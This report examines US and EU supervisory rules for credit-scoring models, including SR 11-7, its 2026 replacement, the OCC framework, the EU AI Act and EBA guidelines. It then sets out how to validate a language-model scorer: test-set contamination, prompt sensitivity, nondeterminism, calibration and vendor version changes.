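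Upstart's treatment of colleges, as Relman Colfax described it in 2024, looks more open to legal challenge. The model groups colleges by their graduates' average income. Upstart calls a college minority-serving if at least 80% of its students belong to the same racial group, and the model compares each of these colleges with the average for all of them. Suppose graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. The model then treats a minority-serving college with an average of $44,000 the same as one of the other colleges with an average of $55,000, because each is 10% above its group's average. A college's racial make-up therefore directly affects how the model treats its graduates.

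Choosing among finished models is the safest method, because the lender considers race only when comparing their results. An opponent could still object that the lender preferred one model for its racial effects. But the same objection would apply to every less discriminatory alternative, and the Fair Housing Act still lets applicants rely on such alternatives.

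## Supervisory rules for credit models in the US and EU

Banking supervisors want credit models to predict default well because enough bad loans can ruin a bank. A model can predict badly even if the lender explains every refusal and treats every group fairly. Supervisors address this risk mainly through model risk management, the practices a bank uses to develop, validate, monitor and govern its models. American supervisors loosened their guidance on these practices in April 2026 and excluded generative AI from it. The EU is adding detailed duties for credit scoring, which apply from December 2027.

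### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance followed a financial crisis in which banks had trusted complex models that underestimated their losses under stress, according to an American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

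SR 11-7 asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, document each one well enough for an outsider to follow, and review it at least once a year. Its central idea was "effective challenge", which meant that competent people who hadn't built a model but had enough influence to get it changed should look for its faults.

Validation had three parts. For the invented scorecard, a validator would first check whether the method and data suited the purpose, such as whether the past borrowers resembled today's applicants. The validator would then compare predictions with outcomes. If the scorecard predicted that 3 in 100 borrowers at the cut-off would default and 6 in 100 did, it had underestimated the risk. Finally, the bank had to keep monitoring the scorecard as applicants and the economy changed.

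SR 11-7 described model risk mainly as a danger to the bank, through financial losses, poor decisions or a damaged reputation. It focused less on errors such as wrongly refusing a few thousand good borrowers, although these cost the bank some profit.

### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance has two names, SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, describes most of these differences:

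| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | Assets of $1 billion or more | Assets above $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods, with simple arithmetic and fixed rules excluded |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour of the review matters more than who reports to whom |
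| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model's risk and importance |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not excluded | Excluded |

The guidance is also explicitly non-binding. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for not complying with the guidance. The agencies still have statutory power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound" practices that result from poor model risk management. The OCC stated in a 2021 rule on the role of its guidance that it doesn't need to issue guidance before using its legal powers.

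An American bank still needs sound scoring models, but there is now no agreed list of steps for showing that it has them. A large bank will probably keep following most of SR 11-7, because it already has the teams and procedures. A bank with $5 billion in assets has less reason to do so. According to the bulletin, the guidance may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models. These could include a bank that makes most of its loans online.

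The OCC also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which had an appendix on safety, soundness and compliance. The general guidance now has to cover scorecards too. A scorecard's points come from a statistical analysis of past loans, so a bank would have only a weak argument that a scorecard is no longer a "model" because its final step is simple addition. The guidance clearly covers boosted trees.

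When a language model only reads bank statements to supply figures for a scorecard, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model. Anyone who validates the scorecard must check whether its inputs are accurate, and would presumably notice if the language model had, for example, counted transfers to a sibling as loan repayments.

### Is a model that can only approve or deny generative?

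The bulletin excludes generative models as "novel and rapidly evolving" but doesn't define them. It is therefore unclear whether the guidance covers, for example, an open language model that a bank fine-tunes on its past loans and restricts to two outputs, "approve" and "deny".

The bank could build it in two ways. In the first, it keeps the language model whole. At the last step, such a model turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers, *h*, and multiplies *h* by a set of weights for each token to get that token's raw score. If the software permits only two tokens, the probability of approval is

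P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*ₐ − *w*_d) · *h*))

where *w*ₐ and *w*_d are the weights for "approve" and "deny". This is the formula for logistic regression, with *h* in place of the applicant's characteristics. In the second design, the bank removes the part that chooses tokens and attaches a small classifier with one set of weights, *w*. If *w* equals *w*ₐ − *w*_d, both systems give every applicant exactly the same score, although the second can't write a word.

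On one reading, the exclusion of generative AI depends on the underlying technology, so the guidance would not apply to either system and the bank would rely on its general risk management. Both systems started as a model trained to generate text, and most of what they have learned came from that training. Limiting the output doesn't remove the problems that presumably led the agencies to exclude generative AI, such as unknown training data and sensitivity to wording.

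On the other reading, the system's classification depends on what it does. Generative AI produces new content, whereas this system sorts applicants into two groups, so it would not count as generative AI. It also fits the guidance's definition of a model, a complex method that uses statistical theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The output "deny" fits this definition because it indicates which of two probabilities was higher, though a bank might object that the word itself isn't a quantity.

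The second reading seems better for this bank. The model has fixed weights and learned from repayment outcomes, and the bank can test it like any other classifier. It would be odd if the answer depended on whether an engineer had deleted some unused weights. The case is different if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because it then generates text that can change the decision. A general-purpose model that the bank rents and only prompts is also harder to bring within the guidance, especially if the vendor keeps updating it.

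Under either reading, the bank does not face criticism merely for departing from the guidance. The choice of reading may matter more in practice for the bank's internal review. Many banks validate whatever is on their model inventory, so if someone classifies the scorer as generative and leaves it off, it might get no independent review. Regulation B's conditions for using age as a predictive variable still apply under both readings.

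### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners published on 4 November, partly fills the gap. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence. The statutory definition the framework cites covers machine-based systems that make predictions or decisions for human-defined purposes, so boosted trees would qualify.

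In a footnote, the OCC explains that the April guidance applies to non-generative, non-agentic models, and that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic ones. Examiners can therefore choose between the guidance and the framework based on the type of model, but the footnote doesn't settle which type the approve-or-deny model is.

The OCC's list of covered activities begins with "credit decisioning." Examiners may judge a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. By that standard, a language model that refuses applicants on its own deserves close attention, even if it is small. A model that drafts refusal letters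 has less authority, but its errors still reach applicants.

Several components bear on a language-model scorer, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary:

- On compliance, AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, though its complexity and opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a violation.
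- Explainability is one factor in classifying the risk of a use, together with matters such as the effect on customers and whether a decision can be reversed.
- For validation, some principles of model risk management "may be instructive". A bank may adapt how often and how independently it validates a system to the consequences of failure, the randomness of the outputs and the pace of change.
- Reliance on outside or continuously updated models is another reason to adapt validation, and a bank's inventory may record where each system came from.

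The April guidance acknowledges that a bank may be unable to validate a vendor's model or get the information it asks for, but states that the principles of model risk management still apply. Separate interagency guidance from 2023 also leaves a bank responsible for activities it hands to a third party. A bank that cannot validate a vendor's model can at least test the model's scores on its own past loans.

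Morrison Foerster's summary of the framework's components uses "may" or "could" in nearly every sentence. The OCC has stated that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that they needn't use it to assess themselves (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). A bank would still be wise to prepare for the topics it covers, since its examiner may consult the framework.

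### Whether light guidance is enough

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports three main objections: the framework doesn't address the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, omits the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk category.

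Existing law partly answers the first objection, because Regulation B already entitles applicants to specific reasons, and the OCC acknowledges that AI can make outcomes harder to explain. A week earlier, Better Markets had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI. Applicants largely have that right on paper, but no one checks whether the reasons are true, and examiners can insist on little under a framework that sets no expectations. Better Markets' other proposal, independent audits of lending models, would do more to address this.

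The objection about boards is somewhat overstated. The framework does discuss them, but says only that they "may" set a risk appetite for AI, name accountable executives and receive reports. This also supports the charge of inconsistency, since the OCC says elsewhere that banks needn't define a separate risk appetite for AI.

The case for light guidance rests partly on how SR 11-7 worked in practice. Orrick notes complaints that examiners applied it more rigidly than its drafters intended, particularly at small banks. It was also written for models that give the same answer every time, and the American Banker piece argues that treating language models the same way created uncertainty and slowed careful projects. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has said that guidance "should not be a barrier" to new tools, according to Tandem's *What are the regulators saying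 about artificial intelligence* (2026). Detailed rules would also become outdated quickly, since a validation standard written for the small models of 2024 would already need revision.

Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that even without such rules, examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. Quartz (2026) reports that examiners are using established tools, including those for outside vendors and consumer protection.

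These are good reasons to replace SR 11-7, but weaker reasons to exclude generative models from its successor. The American Banker article draws the same distinction and warns that examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and challenges its AI. It also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office that SR 11-7 was legally a "rule". That finding does not establish that SR 11-7 was binding, because the office applied the Congressional Review Act, whose definition of a rule can include non-binding guidance.

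The argument from novelty isn't very strong for credit scoring. Although the technology is new, validators still need to know whether borrowers repaid as predicted, just as they do with a scorecard. The agencies could have asked banks to answer that question for any scoring model without prescribing a method.

In April the agencies promised a request for information on model risk management and AI "in the near future", but they don't appear to have issued it by early December 2026. They had also asked for comments on AI in 2021, and the Lawyers' Committee (2021), a civil rights organisation, cited SR 11-7's emphasis on strong governance in its reply. A request for information is only a first step, so the agencies probably won't issue joint guidance on generative models soon.

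Other bodies have published voluntary material in the meantime. In February, the Treasury released an AI risk framework for financial firms with a questionnaire, a matrix of risks and controls, and two guides (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). In September, state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, released questions, document requests and risk tiers that their examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

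### American lenders that aren't banks

The April guidance and the OCC's framework are for banks, so they don't cover an online lender without a bank charter. State regulators are its main supervisors. The *2025 Annual Report* of CSBS, their association, describes them as the licensing authorities and primary regulators of consumer-facing non-bank financial firms. The CFPB can also examine some non-bank lenders, including mortgage and private student lenders.

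Non-bank lenders have the same duties as banks to give reasons and not to discriminate. But no federal supervisor has a general duty to check that a non-bank lender's scoring model predicts default well. The lender's investors have a strong interest in the model's accuracy because they, rather than insured depositors, lose money if it fails. This is a reasonable ground for lighter supervision of the lender's finances, though it doesn't help an applicant whom a bad model wrongly refuses.

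Many online lenders work with a bank that formally makes the loans. The bank then has to manage the lender as a third party, and can require test results and documentation by contract. Bank supervision can therefore reach a non-bank's model indirectly if the partner bank examines the model closely.

### High-risk duties under the EU's AI Act

By contrast, the AI Act lists as high-risk any system that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, and it regulates these systems in detail whether or not the lender is a bank. The listing clearly covers a language model that scores consumers, but not systems that detect financial fraud or score only companies.

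The Act's treatment of data extraction is less clear. It exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task, but never those that profile people, which includes automatically evaluating someone's economic situation. A language model that calculates an applicant's debt-to-income ratio for a lending decision probably profiles the applicant, while one that only converts a scanned payslip into text probably doesn't.

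Most duties fall on the system's provider, or developer. For a language-model scorer, the main ones are these:

| Duty | What the Act requires | What it could mean for a language-model scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Test for unfair refusals, and repeat the tests after changes to the prompt or model |
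| Data quality | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible, and checks for bias | Check the past loans used for fine-tuning and testing |
| Documentation | A technical file that shows how the system works and complies | Describe the model, prompt, cut-off and test results |
| Logging | Automatic records of relevant events | Save the prompt, model version and score for each application |
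| Human oversight | A design that lets people understand the system's limits and override it | Give reviewers enough information and time to disagree with a score |
| Accuracy | An appropriate and consistent level, declared in the instructions for use | Report performance on real loans |

Data quality is the hardest of these requirements to apply. A lender can inspect the loan data it used for fine-tuning, but not the text on which the model was first trained. If a system was developed without training, the Act applies the duty only to test data. A lender that only writes a prompt could invoke that rule, but a supervisor might not accept that no one is responsible for the data used to train the underlying model. The lender can at least show that the borrowers in its test data resemble its applicants.

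The Act sets no minimum AUC. In the LendingClub experiment described earlier, boosted trees ranked loans better than the language models did. It is debatable whether a weaker ranking is "appropriate" when a better method is readily available, but a lender would have trouble explaining why it chose the weaker method.

Human oversight requires that the people in charge can recognise automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It doesn't require a person to approve every loan. An employee who accepts 995 of 1,000 scores without looking at the files shows little evidence of being able to recognise this bias.

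The provider must also run a quality management system, monitor the scorer in use and report serious incidents. Before launch, it must check its own compliance, sign a declaration and register the system in an EU database. No outside body has to approve a credit scorer. For most breaches of these duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms.

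### Provider or deployer

A lender that only uses a system is a deployer and has fewer duties. It must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep logs and tell applicants that the system is being used. Because it scores individuals' creditworthiness, the lender is also among the deployers that must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Not all deployers have to do this.

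Adapting a general-purpose model usually makes the lender a provider as well:

| Arrangement | Provider of the scoring system |
|---|---|
| The lender buys a finished scorer and uses it as instructed | Vendor |
| The lender substantially modifies a vendor's scorer | Lender |
| The lender writes a scoring prompt for a general-purpose model | Lender |
| The lender fine-tunes an open model to score its applicants | Lender |

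In the third case, the developer sold a general tool, and the lender made it high-risk by using it to score credit. The Act assigns responsibility by purpose, so a lender that wrote only a page of prompt text can take on all the duties in the table above. A lender that buys a finished scoring system avoids most of them, which gives banks a reason to prefer specialised vendors.

Fine-tuning doesn't normally make the lender responsible for the underlying model too. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training on a lender's own loans would use far less than that.

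The developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it information about its capabilities and limits. If a lender turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the system's developer must also cooperate and provide reasonable technical access, unless the developer has clearly ruled out such a change. A lender should therefore check whether the terms of use forbid credit scoring before prompting the system to score credit. If they do, the lender could have all of a provider's duties without a right to the help it needs to meet them.

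### When the duties begin

The July amendment postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The GDPR, the consumer credit rules and the discrimination directives already apply.

The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If the cutoff for that exemption moved with the deadline, a lender could introduce a scorer in November 2027 and avoid the duties for as long as its design did not change significantly. This would suit a scorecard, which may run for years without changes. It would help less with a rented language model, because the vendor will eventually retire the version the lender uses, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

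### The EBA's guidelines

The EBA's guidelines on loan origination and monitoring have applied to European banks since 30 June 2021 and cover automated models of any kind, including those used for credit scoring. Under them, a bank should understand a model's methods, assumptions and limits, check the quality of its inputs, prevent bias in its decisions and regularly compare its predictions with outcomes. It should also document the model and have procedures for overriding it. The bank's management body needs to understand the technology well enough to know its limitations.

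Under the guidelines, a bank should consider developing an interpretable model if people will need explanations of the model's output. Every consumer lender needs such explanations, so this advice counts against language-model scorers, although banks need only consider the alternative. The guidelines are not law in the way the AI Act is, but supervisors and banks must make every effort to comply, and national supervisors must say publicly if they don't intend to. The guidelines therefore carry more weight than the new American guidance, and they don't exclude generative AI.

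In November 2025, the European Banking Authority published a comparison of the AI Act's duties for credit scoring with EU banking and payments law. The authority found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, though it expected banks to need some effort to combine the two sets of rules. The Act removes some duplication. A bank that follows the EU's rules on internal governance is treated as meeting most of the Act's requirements for a quality management system, and it can keep its logs and technical file with its other regulatory records. The authority that supervises a bank's finances will normally also enforce the Act's rules on its credit scoring.

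The EBA's conclusion is plausible for paperwork and procedures, because a bank that already validates and documents its models has much of what the AI Act requires. But banking rules and the AI Act partly protect different people. If a language model wrongly refuses half of the creditworthy applicants from a small immigrant community, the bank's default rate doesn't rise and its capital is safe, so a validation based only on losses wouldn't reveal the problem. The AI Act requires a risk assessment to cover this kind of harm, so a bank can't simply reuse its existing validation report.

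## Validating a language-model scorer

Validating a model means gathering evidence that it is conceptually sound, performs well on new data and continues to do so. Under EU rules, banks should validate their credit models this way, while the US guidance does not cover generative AI.

### Conceptual soundness

A validator can read an entire scorecard. If each of the five lines in the invented scorecard has five bands, a computer can check all 5⁵, or 3,125, possible combinations of points. The validator can also confirm that a recent missed payment always lowers the score, and can trace every weight back to the past loans that produced it.

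A lender cannot read how a pretrained language model relates card use to default, and nobody at the lender chose the text from which the model learned that relationship. The lender should check on a few thousand applications whether a higher debt-to-income ratio lowers the score, because Gemma 2 seemed to get this backwards on LendingClub loans. But the next applicant's prompt may contain a combination of details that the sample missed.

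In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables of solved cases and asked it to classify new rows without tools or fine-tuning. On data with two columns, Claude behaved much like a method that copies the answers of the most similar known cases, and the closest standard method agreed with it on 91.6% of points. On real tables with more columns, none of 252 standard models agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of predictions.

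Claude also became less accurate when Garnelo and Czarnecki spread the same data over more columns, and it was the only one of nine methods that did. With 16 or more columns, it usually did no better than always guessing the most common class. It could still copy an answer hidden in one of 60 columns, so the difficulty lay in combining columns. Because the new columns were random mixtures of the old ones, general knowledge about credit couldn't have helped, so a real loan application may be easier.

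The same problem may occur in credit data, though. When Datta and Prahallad cut their prompt from 23 inputs to the eight that mattered most to a random forest, the share of defaulters that Claude Sonnet 5 identified rose from 47% to 54%, while its AUC hardly changed.

### Test loans that the model may have seen

A scorecard developer sets aside some past loans, fits the model to the rest and tests it on the loans set aside. A language model's training text may already include a public test set and its loan outcomes, in which case a good AUC partly reflects memorized outcomes.

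In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions to test whether models had already seen a dataset. They hid a fifth of the columns in a row and asked the model to pick the true values from five options. They detected prior exposure to a popular dataset of Taiwanese credit card defaults in five of six open models.

Their threshold was low, because a model only had to beat random guessing, and it can sometimes do that just by knowing which values are common. But the older method, asking a model to recite rows, misses a lot. On a well-known census dataset, the six models recited no rows, yet the multiple-choice test flagged all of them. These tests can't prove that a model never saw the data or measure how much its score is inflated. Datta and Prahallad used the same Taiwanese data, so Claude Sonnet 5's AUC of 0.72 may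 be inflated.

Garnelo and Czarnecki used a neater check, which in a lending version would put only borrowers who repaid among the solved cases in the prompt and only borrowers who defaulted among the test cases. A method that learns only from the prompt would never predict default, so it would score zero. In the original check, Claude Opus 4.6 got almost every answer right on two famous non-credit datasets. With loans, some right answers could also come from general knowledge about credit, so a lender should probably hide the field names for this check.

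A model's exposure to test data can be hard to trace even when its training data are public. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, re-examined Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on about four million tables. They found all 753 rows of one test set in those tables, including the answers, under slightly different column names. On 65 of 165 datasets, the model did no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer. On one set of bank loans, the model's accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 91.9% for the rule.

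A lender can avoid most of this by testing the model on its own unpublished loans, ideally ones made after the model's training text ends. A model trained in 2026 has learned about the pandemic, so if a prompt dates a restaurant worker's application to January 2020, the score may reflect hindsight. But it takes a year or more to see whether borrowers will repay new loans, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model, whereas a lender can keep a scorecard unchanged until the results are in.

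### The same applicant in different words

A scorecard gives an application the same points however the lender lays it out. An August 2025 study by Azime and colleagues tested how much layout affects language models' performance, using 614 loan records from Ghana, 1,000 from Germany and 1,451 from the United States. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines how often a model's answers are right with how many cases of each kind it finds.

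Changing only the format used to turn the table into text changed both the F1 score and the gap between men and women. The GReaT and LIFT formats, which read more like ordinary language, gave some of the highest F1 scores but also wider gaps. No format was best everywhere. Rewording the instructions mattered much more for the German loans than for the others.

Solved examples in the prompt raised performance by 4.9% to 59.6% relative to a prompt with none. The largest gains were over a weak baseline, because without examples many of the models approved or refused nearly everyone. This also explains some of the perfect fairness results, since a model that refuses everyone treats men and women equally. Examples could also make a model less fair. With eight examples, the equal opportunity difference exceeded 10 percentage points for some formats on the Ghanaian loans. That test set had only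 about 120 applicants, so the exact size of such gaps is uncertain.

Many lenders would choose the examples automatically by looking up similar past loans. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes a useful test for such systems, which keeps the facts of the past cases, reverses their recorded outcomes, and measures how much the new decisions change. If they change a lot, an old mistake in the lender's files could determine the outcome of a new application.

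*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compared asking a model to rate an application from 1 to 5, to answer yes or no, and to rank four applications together, with credit approval as one of the settings. It concludes that such choices can affect results about as much as applicants' demographics do. A lender should therefore validate its scorer with the exact question it will use.

### The same prompt with different answers

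The scorecard gives the invented applicant 575 points every time it runs, but a language model may give different answers to identical prompts, even at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most likely next token. This happens mainly because servers process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changes the arithmetic. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, cite a test in which a large model gave 80 different responses to 1,000 identical requests at this setting.

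Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models 16 times per condition on financial tasks, which didn't include credit scoring. Two small models gave identical output every time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5% of runs. Their conclusion that models like GPT-OSS-120B don't comply with the rules for regulated work is too strong, because the test was small and counted a single changed character as a failure. A lender mainly needs the score and the decision to stay the same.

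When a score is read from token probabilities, it varies most between repeated runs for borderline applicants. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model graded chemistry answers five times. About 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, and in every such case the average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off.

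A few reruns won't reliably identify these cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* started with 65 requests that a model had approved in one, two or three of four runs. In 34 further runs, only 24 of the 65 kept an approval rate between 25% and 75%.

Lenders don't always control a model's settings. GPT-5, for example, doesn't let users set the temperature (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025). A lender that runs an open model on its own machines can get repeatable output with the right controls, according to *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025).

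### Whether a 10% risk means 10% defaults

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual default rates, so that about 10 in 100 borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% default. AUC can't detect poor calibration, because halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. Poor calibration can make unprofitable loans look profitable. With the earlier figures, a gain of 300 on a repaid loan and a loss of 5,000 on a default, a loan with a 4% risk earns 88 on average and one with an 8% risk loses 124, so a lender loses money if the model predicts 4% when the true risk is 8%.

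*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024, were poorly calibrated across 31 datasets, even where they ranked cases well. Conventional models can also be poorly calibrated. In *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), a correction removed 76% of the calibration error of boosted trees on German credit data.

The usual correction, Platt scaling, is a small logistic regression that converts the model's score *s* into a probability of repayment *p*:

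ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

The lender fits *a* and *b* to past outcomes. If *a* = 1.72 and *b* = 2, the invented applicant's score of 0.60 corresponds to repayment odds of about 12.6 to 1, or 575 points on the scorecard. A score of 0.70 corresponds to odds of about 30 to 1, or 600 points, which is the cut-off.

Correcting a model's scores against labelled examples can greatly improve their calibration. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), a correction fitted to 1,000 labelled texts cut DeepSeek-V3.2's average calibration error from 0.534 to 0.028. The task was rating emotion in text, so the correction may work less well on credit data. Good calibration is also not enough, since a model that gives every applicant the average default rate is well calibrated but can't distinguish risky applicants from safe ones.

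Checking calibration takes many loans, because a borrower either defaults or doesn't and nobody observes the true risk. Among 100 borrowers who each have a 10% risk, anything from 4 to 16 defaults would be unremarkable. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by simulating companies whose exact default probabilities they knew. They gave 16 models short memos about the companies, along with 25 solved cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true probabilities. The method is good for comparing models, but a lender still has to check the best one on real borrowers.

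### Models built for tables or credit

The best recent results come from tabular foundation models, which are not language models. Developers pretrain them once, mostly on artificial tables, which can't contain the test loans. To get a prediction, the lender supplies its past loans as examples. The models take columns of data instead of sentences, so their predictions don't depend on wording.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree program tuned for each dataset. Its lead was 0.023 with 750 loans and 0.009 with 30,000, so it may suit a new lender best. But TabPFN-3 understated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while plain logistic regression was off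 by 0.08.

A validator can't read the weights of these models either, and their scores depend on which past loans the lender supplies. Baesens and colleagues recommend gathering separate evidence on the pretrained model, the supplied loans and the finished scoring application.

Language models fine-tuned for finance or tables have done less well. Azime and colleagues found that FinMA, which was trained on financial data, was not significantly better than general-purpose models on JSON input without examples. One version of FinMA had the widest gap in approval rates between men and women on the German loans, at 13 percentage points. Gorla and Puduppully trained Tabula-8B's base model on general instructions without tables, and this alone recovered 92% of Tabula-8B's accuracy on ordinary classification tasks. LendNova is more encouraging because it came close to an industrial baseline.

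A lender also cannot make up the difference by putting all its records in the prompt. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that 100,000 rows of 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens, far more than Claude Opus 4.6 accepts, whereas TabPFN-3 can handle a million rows. A lender whose data are already in a table has little reason to take on the extra work of validating a language-model scorer.

### When the vendor changes the model

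All credit models become less accurate as borrowers and the economy change, which Pratama and Tseng call the dominant failure of deployed credit models. A rented language model can also change while the borrowers stay the same, because the vendor updates the weights or the software around them, and the lender may not notice. The main experiments in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used the "latest" version of a model without recording which version that was, and a lender can easily do the same.

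The invented applicant shows how little it takes. Suppose the lender puts its scorer's output on the scorecard's scale and calculates Shapley values against borrowers just above the cut-off, who average 602 under every version:

| | Old version, JSON | New version, JSON | New version, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | −22 | −8 | −5 |
| Recent missed payment | −6 | −2 | −19 |
| Age of oldest account | +2 | +2 | +2 |
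| Recent credit inquiries | −5 | −3 | −4 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | +4 | +10 | +6 |
| Score | 575 | 601 | 582 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Main reason | Utilisation | None needed | Missed payment |

The applicant's record is the same in all three columns. Moving from refusal to approval takes 26 points, equivalent to a fall in the estimated risk of default from about 7% to 3%, or a rise in the raw score from 0.60 to just over 0.70. Identical runs would rarely differ that much, but a new version or format might change the score by that amount.

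The original letter, which gave utilisation as the reason, was accurate for the old version. Once the vendor retires that version, nobody can rerun the application to confirm this. If the applicant pays down their cards and reapplies, the version that scores them may give more weight to the missed payment.

### A workable test plan

A lender can guard against much of this with five measures:

| Measure | What it cures | What remains |
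|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed, dated version | Unnoticed updates to the model | The vendor can still retire it |
| Store every prompt, setting, version, output and attribution | Disputes about what the model received and returned | No new tests on a retired version |
| Rerun a sample of prompts at least 30 times, mostly near the cut-off | Unstable decisions that nobody knew about | Some borderline decisions still depend on chance |
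| Reword and reformat the same applications | Reliance on one lucky prompt | Wordings that nobody tried |
| Score the same recent loans with a scorecard and compare both with outcomes | Inflated test results and poor calibration | No explanation of why the two disagree |

The lender should decide before testing how many changed decisions it will tolerate. It might require that no more than 1% of decisions change between identical runs and no more than 3% when it reorders the fields. It should also measure disparities between groups for each format, since the most accurate format may not be the fairest. When a score falls near the cut-off, the lender can average several runs or send the application to an underwriter.

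Azime and colleagues advise lenders to keep a validated conventional model as the baseline and to use a language model's output only as decision support until the language model outperforms the baseline on both accuracy and fairness. This is sensible, and the conventional model also gives the lender a fallback if the vendor withdraws the language model at short notice.

A lender that runs an open model on its own machines could keep the weights for as long as it keeps its loan records, so a vendor couldn't retire the model. Identical runs would also be much easier to achieve. A validator still couldn't see what the model learned about credit from its training text, and would have to judge it by its behaviour on the prompts tested. A lender that rents a model from a vendor has to repeat the whole validation plan for each new version, on the vendor's timetable, and often before it can tell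 from the loans approved under the last version whether that version worked.
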